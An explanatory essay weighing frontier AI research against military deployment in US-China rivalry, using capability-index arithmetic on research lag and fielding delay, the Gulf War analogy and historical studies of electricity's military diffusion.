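# Frontier AI research or deployment: which matters more for military advantage between the United States and China

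## What is being compared: research at the frontier and AI in military use

The United States and China both treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of military strength, but analysts of the rivalry disagree about whether that strength comes more from frontier research or from deployment. Frontier research is the effort to build more capable AI than anyone has built so far, while deployment is the effort to get existing AI into the daily work of soldiers, pilots, analysts and planners. Both draw on the same limited money, AI chips and official attention. A chip that is training next year's model can't run this year's model for a headquarters at the same time, and a week spent on export controls leaves an official less time to get software through a security review. A government therefore has to decide how much to put into protecting a research lead and how much into equipping its forces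 with existing AI.

The two governments seem to have different priorities. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes American strategy as a bet on the most advanced hardware and models, and Chinese strategy as a bet on adopting cheaper, "good enough" ones at scale. These descriptions apply to whole economies, and a country's military can follow a different pattern.

American writers on defense also disagree. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, argues that "military predominance is a derivative of AI model supremacy." The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues instead that adoption will determine which of the two militaries wins. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, takes the same view in an interview that Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) quote in *AI and International Security*.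 He compares a military that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw won't open. Pruet and his co-authors work at OpenAI, which sells frontier models, so the prominence they give his remark carries some weight.

The two sides disagree about whether frontier research or deployment is the bottleneck, but they share more ground than their slogans suggest. The War on the Rocks article grants that access to frontier models is necessary but not sufficient, since the armed forces still have to integrate, test and deploy them. The deployment side accepts that AI has to be developed before troops can use it.

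### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is far behind the frontier in late 2026. A country's research lead is the number of months by which its best models precede equally capable models from the other country, and the same number is the other country's lag.

Fielding means putting a system into regular use by military units, beyond trials and demonstrations. The fielding delay is the time between a model's existence in a country and its regular use by that country's military. People often confuse fielding with access, which comes earlier. A Pentagon official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Defense Department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. That figure measures how quickly the department got access. A targeting cell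 or a supply depot still has to test the model, train people on it and change its routines around it before the model counts as fielded.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy or a military until it is in ordinary use. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes military diffusion as "how quickly a promising capability moves from experiment to trusted, fielded use." The first unit to field a system may do so years before the last.

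Compute is the AI chips and running time used to train and run models. Frontier research and military use both need it. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Modern War Institute at West Point points out that open-weight releases let anyone inspect, replicate and build on frontier work. Open-weight releases also complicate the idea of a national lead, since a military can field a model built by a rival country's company.

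### Narrow and general military AI

For years the Pentagon has fielded narrow AI, meaning systems that do one task, such as recognizing vehicles in images or guiding a weapon in the last stage of its flight. A single general model can draft a plan, write code, translate an intercepted message and summarize intelligence reports. According to another article in War on the Rocks, one test before deployment is no longer enough, because general models keep changing after they are tested, while narrow systems do not. Operators also need training so that they trust the output neither too much nor too little. The additional testing and training add to the fielding delay.

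The debate over who leads in AI research is about general models. A country could be a year behind in these and still build an excellent image recognizer, because that depends on a much smaller model and on good pictures of the right targets. Pruet and colleagues set aside "image recognition or late-phase targeting" and study only systems capable of broad cognitive work. They concede that specialized AI is already changing warfare, but expect general models to have the greatest potential to transform security. OpenAI sells general models, so this expectation favors its business. Pruet and colleagues also note that the boundary is blurring as general systems take over jobs that specialized ones used to do.

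### A scale for capability

Measuring how far one model is behind another requires a common scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying approach. Google DeepMind, which develops frontier models itself, funded that paper, and some of its researchers helped write it, but Epoch alone controls the index.

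The method comes from educational testing, where examiners want to compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets a capability *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. Epoch AI fits all three at once, so that they best reproduce the observed results under this formula:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha (C-D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope sets how fast the expected score changes around that point. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so only differences between models are meaningful. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

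The effect of a five-point difference on Epoch AI's index varies by test. Going from 145 to 150 raises a model's expected score from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, but only from 49% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. When Epoch AI launched the index, about five points corresponded to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the research organization METR, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

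According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that feature had improved by 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 in November 2026, up from 169. The trend line for that week was at about 168, so the frontier is somewhat ahead of the pace of 14 points a year, although Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is one data point.

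The index has limits that matter to a military reader. Epoch picks benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy, but usefulness in war is not among the criteria. A highly specialized model can score low and still be very good at its job, so the index is no guide to narrow AI. Developers can also tune models to the tests. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more, in which case the scores understate how far those models trail. A high score also doesn't guarantee good work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own office. None of them, including the two models at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

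### Lag plus delay

The age of the AI that a military actually uses is a sum:

age of AI in use = the country's lag behind the frontier + its military's fielding delay

This example uses assumed numbers, not estimates for the United States or China. Country A has the best models in the world, so its lag is zero, but its military needs 24 months to field one, so its units use 24-month-old capability. Country B trails by 8 months but fields models in 12, so its units use 20-month-old capability. B's units therefore have AI that is four months more advanced than A's, even though B is behind in research.

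At 14 points a year, A's units are 28 points behind the frontier and B's are about 23 behind. The difference of nearly five points is close to one doubling of METR's time horizon, by Epoch's rule of thumb from the launch. In December 2026, for example, A's units would have something about as capable as OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and B's would have something like OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

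B is ahead if A's fielding delay exceeds B's by more than A's research lead. Here the excess is 12 months and the lead is 8. A could restore its advantage by fielding in 19 months instead of 24, or by extending its research lead from 8 months to 13. A month cut from A's fielding delay helps it as much as a month added to its research lead, and much of the policy argument is about which is easier to achieve.

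It also follows that slow fielding doesn't by itself cancel a lead. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that an American lead of a few months is close to meaningless for a military, because fielding takes years. Suppose both countries take 36 months. A's units then use 36-month-old AI and B's use 44-month-old AI, so A keeps its whole eight-month research lead. The argument works only if the trailing country fields AI faster, so it depends on the fielding times of both militaries.

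Faster progress does not put the research leader ahead, in this calculation at least. As long as the frontier keeps rising, 20-month-old capability is better than 24-month-old capability, and a faster rise widens the gap. The table uses Epoch's rate for models without reasoning, its rate since September 2024, and an assumed doubling of the latter.

| Rise of the frontier, points a year | A's units behind the frontier | B's units behind the frontier | B's advantage in the field |
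|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 28 | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| 28 (assumed) | 56 | 46.7 | 9.3 |

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence in three of four measures that AI progress has already accelerated once, apparently because of reasoning models. A speed-up takes time to reach the troops, so the gap between the two militaries today depends on how fast the frontier was rising 20 to 24 months ago. In the table, the lag and both delays are also fixed in months. If faster research lengthened A's lead from 8 months to more than 12, the order of the two militaries would reverse, but because of the longer lead rather than the faster pace itself.

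### What age leaves out

The sum gives the age of a system when its users first get it, and the system keeps aging until it is replaced. Suppose that A replaces its models every 6 months and B every 24. Averaged over the cycle, A's units use 27-month-old AI and B's use 32-month-old AI, so A is ahead even though its systems are older when first used. A military may also lack access to its own country's best model because of a legal dispute or a security rule, which adds to the national lag.

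The number of units with the equipment also matters. An excellent system in one headquarters may matter less than a mediocre one in every battalion. *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for generative models, has 1.7 million active users, more than 42% of the defense population. The figure shows wide use, but someone who asks a chatbot to tidy a memo counts the same as a planner who has rebuilt the staff's work around the model.

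Wide use of AI also requires compute. Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking the sustained rate at which a country can deliver model output of a given quality. They also suggest tracking how long a government would take to bring computing capacity online for national purposes after deciding to do so. A country with plenty of chips could still be slow to do this in a crisis.

The conversion into points assumes that every month of progress is worth about the same. Pruet and colleagues contrast gradual improvement with abrupt jumps, and place between them a "spiky" AI that is extraordinary in a few areas, such as cybersecurity, and ordinary elsewhere. Their example of a jump is in planning, where some military moves look good at first but turn out badly several decisions later. If a move backfires at the fifth decision, a planning system that looks four decisions ahead won't foresee it, while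 one that looks six ahead can use it to trap others. A model that is four months older could therefore be at almost no disadvantage or a large one, depending on whether an ability like that appeared during those months.

Research can also change the military balance without any soldier using the model, by producing a new weapon or sensor. Pruet and colleagues assume, for illustration, that by 2030 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. The following decade would then bring a century's worth of advances, while the United States would still be deploying the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, whose value as a nuclear deterrent depends on their being hard to find. In a case like this, the relevant delay is the time needed to build and install the sensors rather than the time needed to field the model.

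## The case that frontier research matters more

The best-known arguments for putting research first come from people who build or used to build frontier models. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the American rivalry with China into four fronts: intelligence (who develops the most capable models), domestic adoption (who integrates AI best into business and government), global distribution (whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on), and resilience (who stays politically stable through the economic upheaval). Anthropic ranks intelligence first because it expects the capabilities of frontier models to cause the largest geopolitical changes. It also thinks better models help a country on adoption and distribution, because capability is much of what attracts users.

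Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, had made a similar case to the Senate five months earlier. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) lists three dimensions of the competition: the frontier, the worldwide spread of each country's AI, and adoption at home, particularly for national security.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went much further in 2024. His essay series *Situational Awareness* predicts that countries with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every mental task, will completely dominate those without it. He compares the situation to the start of the nuclear age. The essays predate the first reasoning models, but Pruet and colleagues still count them among the widely cited works on AI and security.

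Anthropic, Chhabra and Aschenbrenner all stand to gain if governments believe them. Anthropic sells frontier models, and in its paper it asks Washington for tighter chip controls, action against Chinese copying of American models, and help with exports. Those policies would hold back Chinese competitors or enlarge the market for American companies. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* points out that Anthropic published the paper during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls. Chhabra asked Congress to consider an industry-wide ban on giving Chinese-headquartered companies access to frontier models. Anthropic had already cut them off from its own models, which he said reduced its short-term profit, so a law would mainly bind its competitors. Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment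 fund based on his thesis, according to Lawfare.

Some people who don't sell AI models hold similar views. Pruet and colleagues quote Pat Fitch, a deputy director at the government's Los Alamos laboratory, who says that "the most important thing is to get there first." Goldman and Grossman (2026), a strategist at the National Security Agency and a data scientist at the University of Chicago, call the rush to deploy AI "the wrong race." They would rather militaries competed for "analytic superiority," although they define this to include deploying models as well as building them.

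### The argument in steps

Put together, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. A general model improves at many militarily useful tasks at once.
2. A military can field a new ability within weeks of the model's appearance.
3. Better models speed up research in chips, materials and weapons.
4. Better models also speed up research on AI itself, so a lead grows.
5. Last year's AI, however widely a military has fielded it, is therefore overtaken.

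There is decent evidence that general models improve at many tasks together. Pruet and colleagues observe that large gains in mathematics, coding and writing have tended to arrive at the same time. If that continues, they write, the group that reaches one threshold first will also be first to many others. If abilities improved separately, a government could ignore the frontier and train specialized systems for the few abilities its forces need most. But mathematics, coding and writing are all desk work, and a model that gets better at all three may or may not get better at steering drones through jamming.

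The claim that fielding takes only weeks is more doubtful. Anthropic writes that when a model gains a new ability in targeting or coordinating drone swarms, for example, the government that controls it can field that ability "in weeks, not years." If this held for both countries, the fielding delay would add almost nothing to the sum in the previous section, and the research leader would also lead in deployed capability. But Anthropic's evidence is a discussion of weapons development in Ukraine, as the political scientist Jeffrey Ding notes in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, and a country fighting for survival moves faster than a peacetime military. Weeks seem more plausible for hacking, where a model such as Claude Mythos Preview can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together by itself.

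Anthropic expects AI to shorten development cycles in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials. A lead in AI would then become "a widening lead across the full national security technology stack." A military could benefit even if its soldiers never used the newest model, because the model would help design better equipment for them.

These arguments don't all depend on the same premises. Anthropic's uses all of them. Aschenbrenner's doesn't require militaries to field ordinary models quickly, because he thinks the first superintelligences might be enough even before they are broadly deployed, for instance by paralyzing an opponent's forces through hacking. It does require AI to speed up AI research a great deal, since that is how he expects superintelligence to arrive, so his argument doesn't apply if progress stays gradual.

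Chhabra assumes much less. He says that American military leadership "may turn on" winning at the frontier, and he expects AI to transform science and manufacturing within years. But he treats military adoption as a separate contest that the United States could lose, so he doesn't accept that fielding older AI widely matters little.

### How a lead could grow

A lead in AI research that feeds on itself can widen the gap in capability without putting the follower further behind in time. If research speeds up in proportion to how good the models already are, the leader's capability curves upward and the follower's does the same some months later, so the follower still reaches each level the same number of months after the leader did.

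For the lead in months to grow, the follower has to cover the same ground more slowly than the leader did. If in each month it covers only a fraction *f* of what the leader once covered in a month, then:

$$\text{new lag} = \text{old lag} + (1-f)\times\text{months elapsed}$$

If Chinese labs start eight months behind, as the previous section assumed, and move at three-quarters of the American pace, their lag grows by three months a year and reaches 14 months after two years.

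Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead and thinks the right policies could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If the lead starts at eight months, reaching 12 months after two years would require Chinese labs to slow only modestly, to five-sixths of the American pace. Reaching 24 months would require them to slow drastically, to one-third of that pace.

Anthropic expects a limited supply of chips to handicap China. More chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and as models take over more of the research, chips increasingly substitute for researchers too. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that if China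 can't get millions of chips, the United States might turn a temporary lead into a durable one, because AI can eventually help to make smarter AI.

A follower can also take shortcuts. Anthropic says Chinese labs have stayed close to American ones by smuggling chips, renting computing power abroad and distilling American models, which means training their own models on the outputs. Aschenbrenner worried most about espionage. He thought China could steal the key algorithms, or even a finished model, and build on what it stole. A country that copies successfully doesn't have to do all the research itself, so its *f* could be close to one or even above it.

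Amodei also writes that even if the two countries had equally good AI, China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses, and that its large industrial base would help it further. On this view, the United States needs a research lead to make up for these disadvantages.

### The Gulf War analogy

The Pentagon has used technology in this way before. In *Defense Aerospace and the New World Order*, Perry (1993) describes the "offset strategy" that he and others developed there in the late 1970s. They expected Soviet armored forces in Europe to outnumber their own by two or three to one, and matching them tank for tank was politically and financially unrealistic. So they looked for an "unfair competitive advantage" in reconnaissance and communications, precision-guided weapons, and air-defense suppression. American forces first used these systems together in the 1991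 war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait.

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years is worth. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army. By his account, the American-led coalition at best barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, and the Iraqis had had plenty of time to dig in. Attackers would normally want three or even five times as many soldiers against such defenses, but the coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. He reports that the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

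The coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and fighter jets, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. He is struck that these ordinary advantages, none of them "godlike" in his word, were still decisive. He concludes that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might suffice if AI improves fast enough.

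Perry interprets the war similarly. He compares the coalition's advantage to that of a tank army over horse cavalry. Against air defenses as dense as Iraq's, planners would historically have expected to lose an aircraft on 1 to 2% of sorties, or 30 to 60 aircraft a day at 3,000 daily sorties. The coalition lost about one a day. Perry helped create the program he credits, but the difference is too large to attribute to his pride in it.

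### Why the war was so one-sided

Historians and political scientists have argued for decades about how much of the coalition's victory to credit to technology. In *Victory Misunderstood*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle (1996) made the most detailed case against a purely technological explanation. He finds that the coalition clearly outnumbered Iraq in the theater as a whole, contrary to Aschenbrenner's version. But numbers can't explain the victory either, because the attackers had no local numerical advantage in several key battles. In the Battle of 73 Easting, an American cavalry force attacked a larger Iraqi brigade head-on and destroyed it, losing one vehicle to Iraqi fire and another to friendly fire.

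Better tanks don't explain everything. The Marines fought mostly in 1960s tanks that lacked the Army's thermal sights, modern armor and large guns, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army. At the Army's training center in the Mojave Desert, American units with the modern tank almost always lost to a well-drilled opposing force that simulated the older Soviet tank.

Biddle also gives technology a role. Israel's army in 1967 faced much less skilled opponents too, yet its loss rate was more than ten times that of the coalition in 1991. He takes this as a sign that Iraqi incompetence alone doesn't explain the coalition's low losses, and argues that new weapons made the same mistakes far more damaging.

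He tested the idea with a detailed computer reconstruction of 73 Easting, built by the Army and two research organizations, that let analysts change one condition and rerun the battle. Two Iraqi mistakes mattered most. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, which revealed their positions and stopped no shells. Their forward posts also failed to warn the main force of the attack. The table gives the simulated American losses, out of a force of 68 armored vehicles.

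| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and air supremacy (as in the real battle) | Poor positions, no warning | 2 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions only | about 2 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | No warning only | 5 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Neither | almost 50 |
| Air supremacy only | Poor positions, no warning | 16 |
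| Air supremacy only | Poor positions only | 39 |
| Neither | Poor positions, no warning | 40 |
| Both, but with a strung-out American formation | Poor positions, no warning | more than 25 |

Correcting both Iraqi mistakes hurt the Americans about as much as taking away both of their technological advantages, largely because the technology depended on those mistakes. A thermal sight can find tanks through a sandstorm only if they are exposed. A properly dug-in tank stays below ground level until its own crew sees the enemy, so the fight starts at short range, where the better sight hardly helps. Air supremacy helped indirectly. Weeks of bombing had taught Iraqi crews to leave their vehicles and take shelter when they heard explosions, so when the Americans launched a surprise ground attack, many tanks were empty. With a warning, the crews would have been back inside.

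The simulation covers one battle, and Biddle grants that a simulation isn't reality. Other scholars divide the credit differently. Press, in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, calls air power "neither sufficient nor necessary" for the victory. He gives more weight to the training and equipment of American and British ground troops, and to Iraq's poor timing in invading Kuwait. But Malkasian, in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts*, notes that the belief that technology had won the war survived later campaigns in Bosnia and Kosovo, where American aircraft got most of the credit even though substantial local forces were fighting on the ground.

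The analogy fits frontier research badly in two respects. First, the coalition's advantage lay in equipment that its forces already had and had trained with. Perry dates the development of the main systems to the 1970s and their production and deployment to the 1980s. In 1993 he warned against a plan to continue research while shutting down most production lines. He argued that shelved research is hard to use three or four years later, and that manufacturing skill matters as much as technological skill.

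The other is that, in Biddle's results, the value of better technology depends on the opponent's mistakes. A supporter of the research view could answer that a thermal sight has no judgment, whereas a general model can plan, coordinate units and raise an alarm, so it might supply skill as well as equipment. That is fair, but the follower's AI might supply skill too. If AI a year behind the frontier is good enough to keep an army from making elementary mistakes, the leader's better AI could have much less to exploit.

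### Turning months into decades

The two leads also differ in scale, since the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq and the United States is only months ahead of China in AI research. Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence would turn a lead of months into a much larger military lead. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, an army that started with the horses and rifles of 1900 would have modern tanks within a couple of years, nuclear missiles a couple of years after that, and stealth aircraft soon afterward.

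The arithmetic is simple:

equivalent lead = research lead × speed-up of military research

A century in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, the same rate Pruet and colleagues use in their submarine example. At that rate, leads of one, two and three years are worth 10, 20 and 30 years of progress at the old pace, so the upper part of Aschenbrenner's range does match the Gulf War. An eight-month lead would be worth less than seven years, and raising it to 20 or 30 years would take a speed-up of 30 to 45 times. His claim that mere months could be decisive relies instead on the possibility that AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it within those months.

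Designs still have to be produced as weapons, so faster research can work against the country that leads in it. Suppose the United States designs a weapon eight months before China but takes a year longer to produce it. China's forces will then be four months ahead, and if AI makes research ten times faster, those four months are worth more than three years of progress at the original pace. Faster research widens whatever gap remains after production, whichever country is ahead.

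Chhabra sees production as China's strength. He puts its manufacturing and defense-industrial base at more than twice the size of America's and its shipbuilding capacity at more than 200 times. He told the senators that China is "potentially far better positioned" to exploit powerful AI for military mobilization, and that the United States risks running out of critical munitions within weeks of a war's start. Aschenbrenner avoids this problem by assuming that AI also solves robotics, so that the leader's robot factories multiply and outproduce everyone else. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress. If the robots come late, the United States could lead in invention but still field its inventions later and in smaller numbers.

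### When faster integration outweighs better models

Anthropic concedes that having more intelligent models isn't enough. China could gain advantages that outweigh its models' deficit in intelligence if it integrates near-frontier AI faster and more effectively into its economy and security apparatus, and gets much of the world to use its cheap models. In the worse of the paper's two scenarios for 2028, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, the Chinese state adopts them quickly, and the balance of power shifts toward China. Chhabra similarly warns that the United States could pull ahead on models and still "lose the marathon."

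This concession is hard to reconcile with fielding "in weeks, not years." If both militaries could field a new ability within weeks, the quicker one would gain at most a few weeks, which wouldn't cancel a research lead of several months. Some of the advantage Anthropic has in mind is economic and diplomatic, where the number of users matters as well as the speed, but its scenario includes the military too.

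Anthropic's ranking makes more sense if it depends on the size of the lead. In Anthropic's better scenario, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead, so China gets the equivalent of a 2028 American model in 2029 or 2030. A lead that long would offset an American fielding delay up to a year or two longer than China's, but a lead of a few months would offset very little.

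## The case that deployment matters more

The most developed theory on the deployment side comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries become powerful by spreading a major technology through their economies faster than their rivals do, even if someone else invented it. The theory is about economies, but Ding and Allan Dafoe tested a military version of it on the history of electricity. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon under President Biden, has studied why some armed forces gain much more than others from the same invention.

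### Spreading a technology through an economy

Ding's theory covers general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These technologies keep improving for decades, and they bring their full benefits only once related technologies and working habits have changed too. Factories, for example, got the most out of electricity when each machine had its own motor, which required advances in machine tools as well as in power generation. Ding told China Leadership Monitor in *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that nearly every sector of an economy can use such a technology, so a country that spreads it well gains in almost all of them.

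Someone has to adapt a new technology to each mill, bank and warehouse, which is more than a few brilliant inventors can do. Ding therefore thinks the decisive resource is a broad base of ordinary engineers, along with the schools that train them. During Britain's Industrial Revolution, mechanics' institutes gave night lectures, and trade associations put engineers in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs. Links like these let improvements in one industry reach others, which raises productivity across the economy.

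Ding argues that the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and basic chemical processes through many industries. Earlier scholars mostly held that a country pulls ahead by dominating a "leading sector," a new, fast-growing industry such as chemicals in the late 19th century. Germany did dominate chemicals then, but Ding argues that this didn't make it the leading economy.

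Japan's challenge to the United States in the 1980s and 1990s is a better test, because the two theories predict different outcomes. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply by Ding, discusses the case. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other leading sectors. In the early 1990s Japan's output per person peaked at about 85% of the American level, and its total output reached 71%. If leading sectors were decisive, Japan should have overtaken the United States. Instead, American productivity surged later in the decade as computers spread through the economy, while computers changed Japan's service industries too little to produce a similar surge. By Ding's calculation, the United States still had almost twice as many computers per person as Japan in 2000–05, decades after the first personal computers.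 He credits the wider supply of people trained in computing, many of them through new computer science degrees.

David Kang, one of the reviewers, doubts that diffusion explains much of this. He points out that Japan had far fewer people than the United States and put off economic reforms for a generation. Ding replies that Japan was rich and productive enough to challenge the United States despite its smaller population, but this doesn't answer the point about reform. An economy that resists reform will probably also be slow to adopt computers, so their slow spread may have been a result of Japan's stagnation as much as a cause.

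In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Ding (2023) cites an estimate that rich countries owe 93% of their productivity gains to knowledge from abroad. He also says observers overrated the Soviet Union because they looked at its inventions and overlooked how poorly it spread them. But he grants that the abilities to invent and to spread inventions often go together. The country that pioneers a technique has a head start in using it, and some of the know-how is hard to pick up from outside.

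In the same testimony, Ding told the senators that his argument concerns long-run economic growth and has "less bearing" on other ways AI could affect national security. For some of these, including military power, he said it may be right to look at innovation first. He added that a military can be the first to field an advanced system and still be slow to spread it through its branches and units.

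Economic growth matters to armed forces in the long run, since a richer country can pay for more of everything. But a war in 2030 would depend mostly on what the two militaries have by then, so the book alone can't settle whether research or deployment matters more for military advantage.

### What electricity did for armies and navies

In *Engines of power* (2023), Ding and Dafoe expect a general-purpose technology to improve many military activities instead of producing one war-winning weapon. They also expect it to increase a country's capacity to manufacture arms, and its main effects to take decades. Militaries with access to a strong civilian industry should gain most, because most of the engineers and uses are in that industry. Dafoe worked at DeepMind, but the paper's conclusions don't particularly favor AI companies.

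To test this, they traced electricity through military history from the mid-1800s to the First World War, using engineering journals, archives and the writings of officers who introduced it. Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, telephones and radio. In the First World War, British radio intelligence tracked German submarines, and British codebreakers read Germany's diplomatic messages. People had expected electric weapons instead. In 1896 one publication predicted electric rays of destruction, which never appeared, and in 1911 a magazine imagined that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores from a distance and make guns obsolete.

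Weapons also benefited, though less visibly. Electrical range finders and communications let the new dreadnought battleships aim their heavy guns centrally, which made long-range fire practical. Ding later summed up this history in ChinAI, writing that the main effects were in communication, transportation and logistics.

Ding and Dafoe give detailed dates for two of the military uses, covering one service that adopted each use early and one that adopted it late.

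| Use of electricity | First introduced | First used in war | In wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | 1900 (Britain) | 1904–05 | 1914 (Britain, with gaps) |
| Radio in air forces | 1916–18 | First World War, very ineffectively | 1938 (Germany) |
| Electric firing of naval guns | early 1870s (Britain) | 1914–18 | 1914 (half the British battle fleet) |
| Electric guns in armies | 1950s (United States) | Vietnam War | 1960s (United States) |

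One of the leading navies put radio waves into wide use 26 years after Heinrich Hertz demonstrated them in 1888, and the German air force took 50 years. Civilian adoption was similarly slow, and American factories didn't electrify on a large scale until the 1920s, four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb. Two uses are a small sample, though, and the army weapon in the last row of the table is a weak example. It is a rapid-firing gun that General Electric developed in the 1950s, which looks more like a new invention than a late adoption of an old one.

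Much of the delay was organizational rather than technical. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority aboard ship. The US Army had trouble keeping electricians because a sergeant with the right skills earned about $40 a month, while a civilian earned about $100. The Army also ran its coastal forts on direct current while civilian industry was moving to alternating current, and switched only as the cost of a separate system rose.

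Two militaries are unlikely to be equally slow at fielding a technology, and the longer fielding takes, the more likely it is that ordinary differences between their bureaucracies outweigh a research lead of a few months. If one navy needs 15 years to integrate radio and another needs just 10% less time, the second finishes 18 months earlier, which is more than twice the eight-month research lead assumed in the earlier examples. Delays this long therefore give the deployment side its best answer to the first section's objection that slow fielding doesn't cancel a research lead if both militaries are equally slow.

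Electricity also helped to win wars by making mass production possible. In the Second World War, American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined. By then, Allied bomber commanders ranked Germany's electricity supply among their most important targets.

### Why Russia could build submarines but not a signals network

Ding and Dafoe then compare Britain, which led in military electrification, with Russia, which did not. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, the Germans captured 100,000 Russian soldiers. One of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the skills to encrypt their radio messages properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders. Ding and Dafoe cite George Back, a former US Army chief signal officer in the Mediterranean, and George Thompson, a military historian, who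 both blame the defeat largely on "an almost total lack of signal communication."

Russia's military had tried hard to electrify. It trained scientists, subsidized firms, and in 1904 became the first to jam an enemy's radio in combat. Its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them. But Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own, and when the war cut off imports, its factories couldn't make the missing parts. Its electricity production per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

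To check whether Russia was simply poor and badly run, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which arrived in the same period but had few uses outside naval combat. Russia did much better with submarines. It launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912, and in the Baltic its Bars-class boats sank eight merchant ships in 1916–17, compared with 15 for British submarines during the war. A small group of specialists could run a submarine force, whereas electrifying an army took skilled people and suppliers everywhere. Submarines also spread faster. The first modern one entered service in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet.

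The comparison fits today's rivalry only loosely, because China has a strong AI industry, while Russia lacked a strong electrical one. If the lesson carries over, it is about how well each military can draw on its country's companies and engineers. Ding and Dafoe likewise think that access to a wide pool of AI engineers matters more than star researchers or the most advanced technology for adapting general models to many military jobs. They also acknowledge that electricity is only one case and that it has nothing like the autonomy of some AI systems.

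If AI followed electricity's timetable, starting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its main military effects wouldn't arrive until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe mention evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have their effects sooner, so by their own reasoning AI's may arrive before then. They also set a high bar for adoption, under which a military that had bought one dynamo didn't count as electrified.

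### What an innovation demands of a military

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argues that the ability to adopt a given military innovation depends on having the money to buy or build the technology and being able to change recruiting, training and operations to suit it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. High costs keep poorer countries from adopting an innovation, but rich countries can still fail to make the organizational changes. Those changes are hardest when the innovation alters what a service sees as its central task or lowers the standing of the officers who run the service.

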